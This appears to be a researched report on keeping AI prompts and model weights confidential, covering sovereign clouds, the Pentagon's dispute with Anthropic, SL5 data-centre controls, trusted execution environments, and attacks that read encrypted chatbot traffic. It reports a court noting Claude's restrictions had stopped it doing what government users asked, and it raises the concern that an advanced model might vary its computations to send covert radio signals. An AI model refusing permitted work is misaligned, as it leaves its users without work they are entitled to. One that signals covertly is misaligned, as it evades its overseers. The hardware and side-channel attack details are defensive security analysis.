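An organisation has five main hosting choices, and it can combine some of them. The table assumes a European customer and an American provider.

| Choice | Orders that still reach the data | What the customer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud region in Europe | American and European orders to the provider | Very little; usually the newest models and the lowest prices |
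| Sovereign cloud | European orders; American ones too if an American company owns the service or can get at the data | Some services, early access to new models, and usually a higher price |
| Customer-held keys | Orders to the customer for stored content; orders to the provider for usage records and perhaps future prompts | Some search and support features; all stored data if the keys are lost |
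| Own premises | Orders to the customer, including American ones if it does business there | Most closed models; money for hardware and staff |
| Disconnected network | Orders to the customer, with no remote route through a supplier | Web search, outside tools and quick updates, on top of the costs of own premises |

An ordinary European cloud region gives the least protection against American orders. On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. He said he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without France's agreement, but added that such a disclosure had never happened. The legal power may seldom be used against European public bodies, but a customer planning for a serious dispute between governments can't rely on past restraint.

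The term "sovereign cloud" covers two different arrangements. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, has European legal entities and staff but an American parent. Amazon can make disclosure harder by denying its American staff access, and a court would then have to decide whether the parent still has control. In France, Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, a company that runs Microsoft's software. Microsoft would have little to hand over if it had no access. Bleu still depends on Microsoft for updates, so American policy could degrade the service even if no American order could obtain the records.

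An organisation that runs a model on its own premises can use only models whose makers release or license the weights, and these are usually less capable than the best closed models. The hardware is expensive, and a single hospital will leave much of it idle at night. A weaker model may be good enough for summarising discharge letters, but for hard diagnostic questions or complex programming, the loss of capability could matter more than a remote chance of an American warrant.

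Disconnecting the network mostly protects against intruders and suppliers. A domestic court can still order the owner to produce the records, and an administrator can still take a disk out of the building. Disconnection makes sense for defence and intelligence work, but few hospitals could justify the inconvenience.

The Frankfurt hospital would probably get the best value from an ordinary region with short retention and keys held outside the provider's systems. The health ministry has more reason to pay for local ownership, because foreign governments have a direct interest in its price negotiations.

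### The EU's proposed sovereignty tiers

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would rank cloud services in sovereignty tiers. The tiers are meant to spare each public buyer from having to work out alone which governments can demand the records. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must still agree on a text before the act becomes law, and they may change the tiers substantially.

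The Commission had already tried out such a ranking for its own purchases. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025 has five levels:

| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0 | Non-EU parties have exclusive control |
| 1 | EU law formally applies, but authorities can enforce it only to a limited extent |
| 2 | EU law applies and authorities can enforce it, but important foreign dependencies remain |
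| 3 | European parties have meaningful influence, and foreign control is marginal |
| 4 | Europeans have complete control, with no critical foreign dependencies |

The framework considers a service's ownership and legal exposure, who operates it, and where its hardware and software come from. Bleu's dependence on Microsoft would therefore count against it even if Microsoft could not read any prompts.

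Supporters argue that public bodies need to consider who owns a service because contracts cannot override a foreign statute, as Microsoft's testimony showed. They add that common tiers would give European companies a large enough market to justify building data centres. Without that market, each ministry acting alone would reasonably choose the cheaper and more capable American service, and the European alternative would never improve enough to compete.

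The US Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, has opposed ownership-based rules of this kind since the EU considered them for an earlier cloud-security certificate. It argues that the rules discriminate against companies based on where they are headquartered, however good their security is. It also argues that European customers would have fewer services and higher prices, and that other countries might respond with barriers against European firms.

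The Chamber has an obvious interest, but part of its argument is sound. European ownership does not prevent the use of a stolen password, which scored higher than an American legal order in the ministry's table, and a small local provider may well have weaker defences than Amazon or Microsoft. But even excellent security does not exempt a provider from a valid legal order. A sensible tier system would score resistance to hackers and exposure to foreign law separately, and require the highest tiers only for records that a foreign government would plausibly seek.

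### When the customer fears the provider

The Pentagon had a different worry in its dispute with Anthropic. It feared that a domestic supplier might interfere with its operations.

Anthropic allowed the Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, to use Claude for most purposes, but its contracts excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On 3 March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

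The government argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might restrict or alter a model during an operation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two to one. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion and said that balancing such risks was a matter for the president and the secretary. It also rejected Anthropic's claim that the department had punished the company for its views on regulation.

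In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a parallel designation under a different law. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The government had first relied on the idea that Anthropic had a back door into deployed systems, but by the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that it had none. The government's version of Claude records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't see them or directly observe how the department uses the model. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

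The judge found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had suggested using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, and the department kept negotiating with the company afterwards.

Anthropic has much the stronger argument on the specific question of leaks. The reasons Stanciuc reports from the appeals ruling concern refusals and control, and the California record describes a deployment that the provider cannot see inside. The government's worry about dependence is more reasonable, since no buyer can fully check what a closed model's next version will do. But that worry applies equally to Anthropic's competitors, and it is a better reason to choose another supplier than to forbid contractors to use Anthropic's models.

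Other customers can address the same worry in their contracts by asking for a list of everyone with remote access, a model version that changes only with their approval, and enough notice to move elsewhere.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

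## Securing the building, the machines and the data in memory

Contracts and privacy laws do little to stop someone who can reach the server itself, such as a repair technician, a company renting the next row of machines, or a soldier. A provider can keep such people out of the building and use chips that keep data unreadable even to someone standing beside the server. It needs both, because technicians have to come in to make repairs, and researchers have broken the chips' protection with equipment costing as little as $50.

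### What an attacker gains by getting close

A person in the server room can bypass the firewalls and login systems that stop most attacks over the internet. A device the size of a plug can copy the traffic on a cable or give an outsider a radio link into a network that has no internet connection. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reprints RAND's list of attack techniques, which includes physical ones such as planted devices and a military takeover.

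An attacker can also alter a part before it arrives. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that draws on 21 experts, warns that cables, cooling equipment and power systems can give attackers hidden access, just as chips can. Simeon Gilding, who once ran offensive cyber missions for Australia's signals intelligence agency, has described an exercise in which officials imagined directing a supplier of 5G telephone equipment. They concluded that "we could be awesome, no one would know", according to Collins and Bronk (2025), in *AI Geoeconomics*. The exercise was hypothetical and concerned telephone networks, but the participants knew the work well, and AI data centres buy their equipment in much the same way.

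Some attacks don't require touching the machine. A chip's power use and the faint radio signals it gives off vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. An attacker can record these variations during many encryption operations, guess at one small piece of the secret key, predict how the power use would vary if each guess were right, and keep the guess that best fits the recordings. Repeating this for each piece recovers the whole key. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks. Outsiders can't easily check, because the manufacturers keep their designs secret.

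### Shared buildings and data centres abroad

In colocation, several companies rent space for their servers in one building and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026) say in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, published by the national security site Lawfare, that more than 90 percent of the world's public data centres work this way. They argue that an American AI company's servers could be inches from those of a Chinese tenant subject to China's intelligence laws. Landlords rarely advertise who else is renting. Contractors on short jobs constantly swap servers, so a tenant or technician who visits often could plant a device or exchange a part despite the keycards and cameras.

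The argument is plausible, but Shah and Feldman give no example of a tenant stealing from an AI company. Their opening case is a Chinese-owned facility that American officials closed in 2024 because it stood near a nuclear missile base, not because of anything it did to a neighbour. They also say colocation accounts for only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, which suggests that most shared sites are small. The largest training clusters tend to have their own buildings, so the danger is probably greater for inference servers placed near users and for the smaller companies that run gateways and tools.

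American rules offer little help. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify who was using their servers to train AI models. A January 2025 rule restricted where companies could store model weights and required them to keep the weights on servers separate from those holding other companies' data. Shah and Feldman describe both efforts as effectively dead, and say the administration shelved a draft restriction on Chinese data centre equipment in early 2026. Investment, export and supply-chain rules remain, and Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) describes them as a complex environment with no single framework.

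A building abroad can also face military attack. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Sprinklers and other fire systems then caused water damage. Brookings, a Washington think tank, is also concerned about theft, sabotage, and host governments that can lawfully demand data or use an expensive building as leverage in a dispute. It plans to estimate in later papers how likely each danger is. The project is partly funded by Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centres around the world.

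There are still good reasons to build abroad. Connecting a large site to the American electricity grid can take years, and some counties have temporarily banned new data centres. Other countries offer cheap energy, quick permits and subsidies, and the Gulf states also bring capital. Servers close to users answer faster. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) makes a strategic case for building AI infrastructure across the democracies, and *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) also favours partnerships abroad. Even Shah and Feldman want secure American hubs overseas, partly so that allies have an alternative to Chinese providers. A Malaysian company that can't get an American service nearby may send its prompts to a Chinese one.

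Brookings suggests asking which work can safely go to which country. That is the right question, but separating training from inference doesn't fully answer it, because a server in Kuala Lumpur needs a copy of the weights to run the model. Moving inference abroad therefore moves the provider's most valuable asset too. A provider could keep its best model at home and offer an older one abroad, or rely on hardware that protects the weights from local staff. The calculation may be reversed for customers such as the Frankfurt hospital in the last section, which would be sending its data abroad if it used a server in Virginia.

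### The SL5 Standard

When IAPS wrote its report, no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. Thiergart's task force has since drafted one for SL5, the highest of RAND's levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out 43 controls in 10 families. Each control starts from an entry in the US government's general catalogue of security controls and adds what an AI developer would need. Nearly half are in two families, one for protecting systems and communications and the other for the supply chain.

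The draft starts with facilities, hardware and workforce because these take longest to change. A company can rewrite its software in months, but it can't easily add radio shielding to a finished building, and a chip maker must include security features before it sends a design to the factory. Vetting and training enough trusted staff also takes time. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so it argues that they must start this work now, even if they never activate SL5.

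Three of the controls show how demanding the standard is.

The first restricts who may enter the areas that hold protected information. Only people at the highest of five vetting levels may go in unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including the manufacturer's repair staff, needs a constant escort, and the company logs what they do. Staff fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and the company rescreens those at the highest level every 13 months. The weak point is that a private company can't search government intelligence files. The draft doesn't settle whether the company's vetting is good enough or how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard.

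The second control limits emissions. Racks that process the protected models must sit in metal enclosures that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The room's walls also need shielding, and its power supply needs conditioning so that outsiders can't read anything from the electricity lines. Thiergart and colleagues worry about deliberate signals as well as accidental ones, since an advanced model might vary its computations to send a message by radio. They have not settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

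The third control separates the AI chip from the computer that hosts it. In an ordinary server, the host's processor can read much of the AI chip's memory, so an intruder who takes over the host can copy it. The standard requires the AI chip itself to control which parts of its memory the host may read, and to enforce those limits even against an administrator. Buyers must test a sample of chips before accepting them. Thiergart and colleagues say commercial chips still fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host processor's protection to isolate their memory.

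Even if a chip fully met this requirement, an intruder who controls the host might copy out a secret by running approved operations, each of which looks harmless, in an unusual order. The draft suggests having the chip check the order, or combining operations into larger approved blocks. It lists the practicality of both as an open question.

### What it would cost

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars. He proposes first building small prototypes that would run models but not train them from scratch.

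Lost productivity may matter more to a company in a race, and no one has published a good measurement of it. Researchers would lose internet access on the protected network. They could not write and run code interactively on the machines that hold the weights, because every program would first need testing and a digital signature. They also could not use phones, wireless devices or video calls in protected rooms. Thiergart told the 2025 conference that the extreme separation of information common in government would impose "prohibitive productivity costs", and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. To address the reluctance to move, the draft would allow protected offices in cities such as San Francisco, connected to the data centre through encrypted links. MATS, a research training programme, offers its fellows a project to measure researchers' productivity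 behind such an air gap.

People also disagree about who should pay and who should be in charge. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies can't reach SL5 without the state, because only a government can provide the necessary counterintelligence. Nevo wants the government to own the facilities and run them in partnership with industry. That might well keep out foreign spies, but it would not reassure a European health ministry worried about the American government.

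Most customers will never use an SL5 system. The draft prohibits any connection from the protected network to outside networks, and the system is mainly for a company's own AI research. Thiergart listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all at SL5. A provider that serves the public can still use individual controls, such as escorts and tests of delivered chips, in its ordinary data centres.

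### How a trusted execution environment works

A service that has to stay connected can use a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a processor introduced in the first section. Suppose the Frankfurt hospital sends a patient's discharge letter to a model running inside one.

1. *Measured start-up.* When the server starts, a small program built permanently into the chip computes a fingerprint of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on. Changing a single character in any of them produces a different fingerprint.
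2. *Attestation.* The hospital's software sends the server a random number. The chip signs this number together with the fingerprints, using a secret key tied to that particular chip. The random number shows that the statement is new and not a recording of an old one.
3. *Release of keys.* The hospital's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved programs. If everything matches, it encrypts the letter so that only the sealed environment can open it. A provider can guard its weights in the same way, by releasing the key to them only to approved software.
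4. *Encrypted memory.* The processor decrypts the letter only inside itself and encrypts whatever it sends to the separate memory chips. If the model runs on an AI chip, the processor checks that chip's attestation too and sends it the letter over an encrypted link.
5. *Deletion.* After answering, the software discards the letter and the temporary keys. Any encrypted remnant is useless without its key.

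The slowdown from confidential computing is small enough for ordinary use. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for most typical requests to a language model. Most of the slowdown came from moving encrypted data between the processor and the AI chip.

The approved list needs the most human judgement. Attestation shows which program is running, but someone has to read that program to know whether it copies prompts to a log. If the provider writes the software, approves it and keeps it secret, the hospital learns very little from attestation.

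### Apple's and Google's designs

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, deals with this problem by publishing the software for researchers to inspect. An iPhone sends requests it can't handle itself to servers built around Apple's own chips. Apple records the fingerprint of every production release in a public log that it can add to but not secretly edit, and the phone encrypts each request only for servers whose attestation matches an entry in the log. A secret version for spying on one customer would therefore either fail the phone's check or appear in the public log.

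Apple also removed the remote command line that administrators normally rely on, and it allows only predefined kinds of log entry to leave the servers. The servers delete each request after answering it and create new storage keys at every restart. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address, which makes it hard to steer a particular person's requests to a compromised machine. Apple takes detailed images of each server's components before it seals the server and activates a tamper switch, and it checks the server again when it arrives at the data centre. An outside observer monitors the process.

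In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini, and that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute. Google therefore need not receive any prompts, just as DeepSeek need not receive prompts sent to a server in Seoul that runs its weights.

Google announced its own Private AI Compute in November 2025, at first for features on its Pixel phones. It runs Gemini on Google's AI chips and uses protected AMD processors for the surrounding software. The phone checks the first server's attestation before sending anything, and the servers then check one another. Google says it discards inputs and answers when the session ends, and a relay hides the user's network address here too.

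The security company NCC Group reviewed Google's design in 2025. It found a timing flaw in the relay that could identify users under certain conditions, which Google considered low-risk because many people use the system at once. NCC Group also concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". This kind of system protects users well against a curious employee or an intruder with a stolen password, but less well against the company that designs the chips, writes the software and owns the building. Apple's public log makes deliberate exposure of user data by Apple easier to detect, but users still have to trust Apple's hardware.

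Meta has built a comparable system, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp. In 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference, but presented it as research rather than a product. An organisation that wants this protection for its own assistant can run an open-weight model on virtual machines with Nvidia's protected mode, which Microsoft and Google rent out. It then has to maintain the software and check the attestations itself.

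### How researchers broke the hardware

Most published physical attacks target the connection between the processor and its memory chips. The data on that connection is encrypted, but manufacturers gave up some of the stronger checks used in earlier designs so that they could protect very large memories at full speed. Writing the same data to the same address produces the same encrypted result each time, and the processor can't always detect when the memory returns the wrong data.

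Battering RAM, which a team led from KU Leuven in Belgium published in autumn 2025, exploits the second weakness. The attacker needs brief access to the server to insert a homemade circuit board, costing about $50, between the processor and an older type of memory called DDR4. The board behaves normally during start-up, so the server passes its checks, including one that AMD added after BadRAM, a similar attack in 2024. The board then redirects protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls. The researchers could read and change protected data on Intel's SGX and undermine attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP.

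TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, extended such attacks to newer DDR5 memory. The attack requires physical access, administrator control of the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers recorded encrypted traffic and looked for repeated patterns, which eventually revealed secret keys, including those Intel machines use for attestation. With the attestation keys, they could forge statements that a machine was protected. They could also make an AI job on an Nvidia chip look protected when it was not, because Nvidia's scheme depends on the host processor being trustworthy.

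Forgery is worrying because an attacker can do it without breaking into the provider's data centre. They can buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to vouch for a fake machine elsewhere. A customer's software should therefore check both that a machine's chip is genuine and that the machine belongs to the provider.

Intel and AMD replied that their products do not promise to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. Their position is defensible for a well-guarded building, where an attacker would have to bribe an employee or intercept a delivery. It is much weaker for small hosting companies, or for networks in which anyone can contribute a server, because the machine's owner may be the attacker. A government that could compel a provider to cooperate would also have the necessary access.

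Some later attacks need no physical access. In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA research centre in Germany published StackWarp, which lets a malicious operator of an AMD server interfere with the protected programs running on it. AMD had a fix, as manufacturers often do for flaws that software can exploit. Attestation can show whether a server has installed the fix.

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues call for more protection than current chips provide. They want tamper protection around every place where data is unencrypted, possibly including a mechanism that erases secrets when someone opens the hardware. They also warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other defence.

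### What the hardware leaves visible

Even a perfect trusted execution environment would not hide the length and timing of messages, and the next section shows how much an observer can learn from these. The approved software may also keep records, such as a count of tokens for billing or an error report that happens to include part of a prompt.

The table matches the main threats to the controls that address them.

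| Threat | Building controls | Hardware controls |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour plants a device | Separate locked rooms; escorts | Encrypted memory and links limit what it can read |
| A technician installs an altered part | Inspection; two people present | Start-up checks catch altered software, but may miss an altered circuit |
| Someone reads power use or radio signals | Shielded rooms and racks; conditioned power | Little in current AI chips |
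| An administrator copies the memory remotely | None | Trusted execution environment |
| Someone taps the connection to memory | Guards; sealed servers with tamper switches | Weak in current commercial chips |
| A fake machine uses a stolen attestation key | None, if the key came from a server elsewhere | Helps only if customers also check who owns the machine |
| A drone hits the building | Reinforcement and air defence, at high cost | None |
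| An observer studies message sizes and timing | Neither | Neither |
| The approved software logs prompts | Neither | Neither; outsiders must inspect the code |

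## Hiding what encrypted traffic reveals

Anyone on the network path, from an internet provider to a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi, can record the size and timing of encrypted messages. Researchers have used these recordings to work out what a user was asking a chatbot about, and sometimes to reconstruct much of the answer.

### How an answer shows through encryption

Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token, or piece of text, as soon as the model produces it. Web encryption adds roughly the same number of bytes to every message, so a longer token makes a longer packet, the unit in which data crosses a network. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's chatbot wrapped each token in 102 bytes of fixed data, so a packet of 107 bytes carried five characters. The time between packets follows the model's pace, which depends on the model, the load on the server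 and sometimes the text itself.

A list of word lengths still fits many sentences. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) give the example of a short sentence with an unknown four-letter noun and an unknown five-letter noun, which has almost 800,000 possible readings. They narrowed the possibilities by training a language model to turn lengths into sentences, using its guess at each sentence as a clue to the next. They also trained it on the target chatbot's answers, which are full of stock phrases.

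This method accurately reconstructed 27 percent of answers and revealed the topic of 53 percent. For answers on topics missing from the training data, it revealed the topic of only 28 percent. Most of the companies that Weiss and colleagues warned changed their systems within a month. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* announced one such fix, which adds a random amount of filler to each message. According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), padding and the grouping of tokens have since made the original attack ineffective.

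### Whisper Leak

An eavesdropper doesn't need to read people's messages to learn who is asking about a forbidden subject. In *Whisper Leak* (November 2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft showed how to look for the subject in encrypted traffic, and tested 28 models from major providers.

For each model, the researchers sent 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, on subjects such as rainbows and coding courses, for a total of up to 21,716 conversations per model. They inserted random spaces into the questions so that stored answers would not distort the timing (the next section covers leaks from shared caches). They then recorded the size of each encrypted message and the time before the next one.

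They trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the money-laundering questions: LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees; an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step; and a version of the language model BERT adapted to take packet sizes and gaps in place of words. They kept 20 of the 100 phrasings out of the training data to test the classifiers on unfamiliar wording.

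McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A classifier gives each conversation a suspicion score, and the eavesdropper flags conversations that score above a chosen threshold. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that really concern the topic. *Recall* is the share of conversations on the topic that get flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more of those conversations but usually causes more false alarms. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it is 100 percent for a perfect classifier. Random guessing would have scored about 50 percent here, because about half the conversations were on the topic.

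The best classifier scored 98 percent or more on 13 of the 28 models, according to the paper's table of results, although the number in its text is 17. These included models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Packet sizes alone were usually enough. Google's Gemini models and Amazon's Nova models leaked less, with scores of 82 to 84 percent and 71 to 78 percent respectively.

### Why a rare topic is harder to find

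In real traffic, far fewer than half of all conversations concern money laundering. Suppose an internet provider carries a million conversations and 100 of them, or 1 in 10,000, are on the topic. Even a detector that wrongly flags only 1 percent of the other conversations would flag 9,999 of them.

| Detector | Target conversations found | Innocent ones flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds all; 1% false alarms | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
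| Finds half; 0.1% false alarms | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Finds a fifth; 0.001% false alarms | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Finds a fifth; no false alarms | 20 | 0 | 100% |

Accuracy, the share of all conversations that a detector classifies correctly, is almost useless here, because a detector that never flags anything is 99.99 percent accurate, while the first detector is 99 percent accurate. An eavesdropper with limited staff would prefer the third or fourth detector, which misses most targets but wastes little of their time.

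McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this 10,000 to 1 ratio. For 17 of the 28 models, the eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms. For eight of those 17, it could find up to 50 percent, which is why Microsoft gives a range of 5 to 50 percent in its own account.

The claim of no false alarms rests on a small test. Four models' precision fell from 100 percent at 20 percent recall to exactly 10.5 percent at 50 percent recall. A single false alarm among about 2,340 innocent conversations, a fifth of the Quora set, would produce that figure. A detector that raises no false alarms in 2,340 conversations could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about one in 780, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, it would flag about 1,280 innocent conversations alongside 20 real ones in the million conversations. McDonald and Bar Or repeated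 each test on five random splits of the data, which narrows the uncertainty somewhat, and they advise reading the projections conservatively.

The test was also easy in some ways. It used one topic, money laundering, and the innocent questions were mostly unrelated to it. A classifier that can tell questions about money laundering from questions about rainbows may not be able to tell them from questions about tax evasion or bank regulation. Each conversation was a single question and answer, whereas real users ask follow-up questions and paste in documents.

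A patient eavesdropper might do better than the test suggests. In a larger experiment on one model, the classifiers kept improving as the training data grew. An eavesdropper can also wait until the same person triggers several flags. If false alarms were independent, a detector with a 1 percent false alarm rate would wrongly flag two given conversations only once in 10,000 times. In practice they would not be, because a compliance officer at a bank might trigger the detector every day. A police state that can easily check 10,000 people by other means may also accept a precision of 1 percent.

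### Leaks from speeding up the model

Many providers make their models faster with speculative decoding. A small model, or a lookup in stored text, guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses at once. Several tokens go out together if the guesses are right, but only one goes out if the first guess is wrong. Predictable passages therefore produce a different pattern of packets from surprising ones.

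In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tested whether this pattern could reveal which of 50 medical questions a patient had asked. Random guessing would be right 2 percent of the time. With the model set to vary its answers only a little, they identified the question 78 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the speed-up method. The 78 percent came from the most realistic test, on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles away, where accuracy fell to 24 percent when the answers varied more.

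The attack was weaker when Wei and colleagues did not know the questions in advance. They trained the classifier on 50 common diseases and counted a prediction as right if the disease had similar symptoms. The classifier was right 23 to 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for random guessing. That accuracy would be poor for a diagnosis but might still be useful to an insurer or employer.

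Padding every token to the same length doesn't stop this leak, because the number of tokens in each packet still varies. Timing can also reveal the pattern. Carlini and Nasr report, in an abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, that timing revealed the topic with over 90 percent precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could tell certain messages apart or infer the user's language. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) also found leaks of this kind in public services.

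One speed-up method exposes data to ordinary users as well as eavesdroppers. It takes its guesses from a store of earlier text, so tokens that arrive together must be in the store. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 different sequences in three hours by asking for suitable paragraphs and watching which tokens arrived in groups. A provider that filled such a store with customers' conversations would expose those conversations to other customers. Providers should use only public text, or at least remove names and other identifying details.

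### What each defence achieves

The available defences change packet sizes, timing or both. The table compares their measured effects, but the rows come from different models and attacks, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Defence | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | AUPRC fell from 97.5% to 92.9% (McDonald and Bar Or); identification of medical questions fell close to guessing for two speed-up methods, but only to 27–34% for a third (Wei and colleagues) | Up to 8.7 times as many bytes of text |
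| Padding every packet to one size | Identification fell to guessing, 2% (Wei and colleagues) | 230 times as many bytes of text |
| Grouping tokens in fives | AUPRC fell from 98.2% to 94.8% on GPT-4o mini, and much further on most other models tested (McDonald and Bar Or) | Text appears in jumps |
| Adding fake packets | AUPRC fell from 98.1% to 93.3% (McDonald and Bar Or); doubling the number of packets cut topic accuracy from about 90% to 12–39% in a simulation (Zhang and colleagues) | Two to three times the traffic in the first test; no added delay |
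| Sending the whole answer at once | Removes individual token lengths and gaps; total length and time remain | The user waits for the full answer |

The increase was 230-fold because Wei and colleagues padded each packet to 1,024 bytes, and a token is only a few bytes long. Even so, an answer of 1,000 packets would take only about a megabyte, roughly as much as a photograph. Few users would notice that, though it would be a real expense for a provider with a billion users. Padding doesn't hide the time between packets, so a careful provider would also send them at regular intervals.

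Sending the whole answer at once is the simplest defence, and it suits any task where nobody is reading the answer as it is generated. The total response time is still visible, however. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work in which it helped reveal the language of a translation, because some languages need more tokens than others.

Random padding barely changed the AUPRC, yet Microsoft says its version reduces the attack to a level it considers "no longer a practical risk". These claims may be compatible, because a modest fall in AUPRC can make a detector much less useful when the target topic is rare. In the main experiment, the attack on GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's cloud scored 93.4 percent without padding. With 10,000 other conversations for every target, its projected precision was 100 percent when the eavesdropper sought 5 percent of the targets, but only 2.3 percent when they sought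 10 percent. However, Microsoft was judging its own product, and a projection for padded traffic would have been better evidence than the AUPRC alone.

### Which providers adopted them

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025 and collected all their results before the fixes. OpenAI and xAI responded in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI adds random text to each piece of a streamed answer in a field called "obfuscation", and Microsoft copied this design. Mistral added a similar field called "p". Other providers, which the paper does not name, declined to act or never replied.

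Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already grouping tokens, probably for efficiency rather than privacy. Claude 3 Haiku sent about six tokens at a time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 18. For both models, projected precision was still 100 percent at 5 percent recall but fell to 4 percent or less at 10 percent recall.

A provider's padding protects only the connection it is applied to. If a hospital builds its own chatbot on a padded service, the hospital's server removes the padding and sends the text on to the doctor's browser. Zhang and colleagues found that popular web toolkits send this text one token at a time, which recreates the original leak. Of the seven common arrangements they examined, only the large vendors' own chatbots had full protection. Zhang's team could pick the right topic out of ten about 90 percent of the time for a chatbot built on GPT-4o, compared with 73 to 81 percent for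 a direct connection to GPT-4o. They named Cloudflare as the only company that said it padded direct connections, so these figures probably don't reflect OpenAI's August fix.

Zhang and colleagues also claim to recover whole conversations with an average success rate of 95 percent, but they counted a recovery as successful if it was at least 50 percent similar to the original. The medical prompts also followed a template, and the sample prompts that their system retrieved were already about 94 percent similar in meaning to the real ones before any reconstruction. The result is worrying for an app that asks every patient the same questions, but it is much weaker evidence about free conversation.

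### What researchers found in 2026

Later work suggests that hiding packet sizes alone will not protect AI agents, which call a model many times to complete one task. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 chats with ten small open models and thousands of tasks by teams of agents. Their classifier correctly identified which of ten kinds of task a team was doing about 86 percent of the time. When they removed all information about size, it was still right 54 to 59 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing, because the rhythm of planning, delegating and checking still revealed the task.

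For ordinary chats, Pouryousef and colleagues could identify which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as a summary or a piece of code, 67 percent of the time from the answer's traffic alone. Rewording prompts reduced their accuracy in identifying the model from 93 to 70 percent. But they did not test padding, grouping or fake packets on live traffic. They also ran the agents on their own server and gave the classifier a fixed list of possible answers. A real observer would face interrupted connections and tasks that fit none of the categories.

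*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which considers how employers could find unauthorised AI tools, points out that traffic analysis takes a lot of work. The observer needs a place on the network to record traffic and a separately trained classifier for each agent and provider, and the result is only a probability. An intelligence agency or a national internet provider can meet these requirements more easily than a criminal can.

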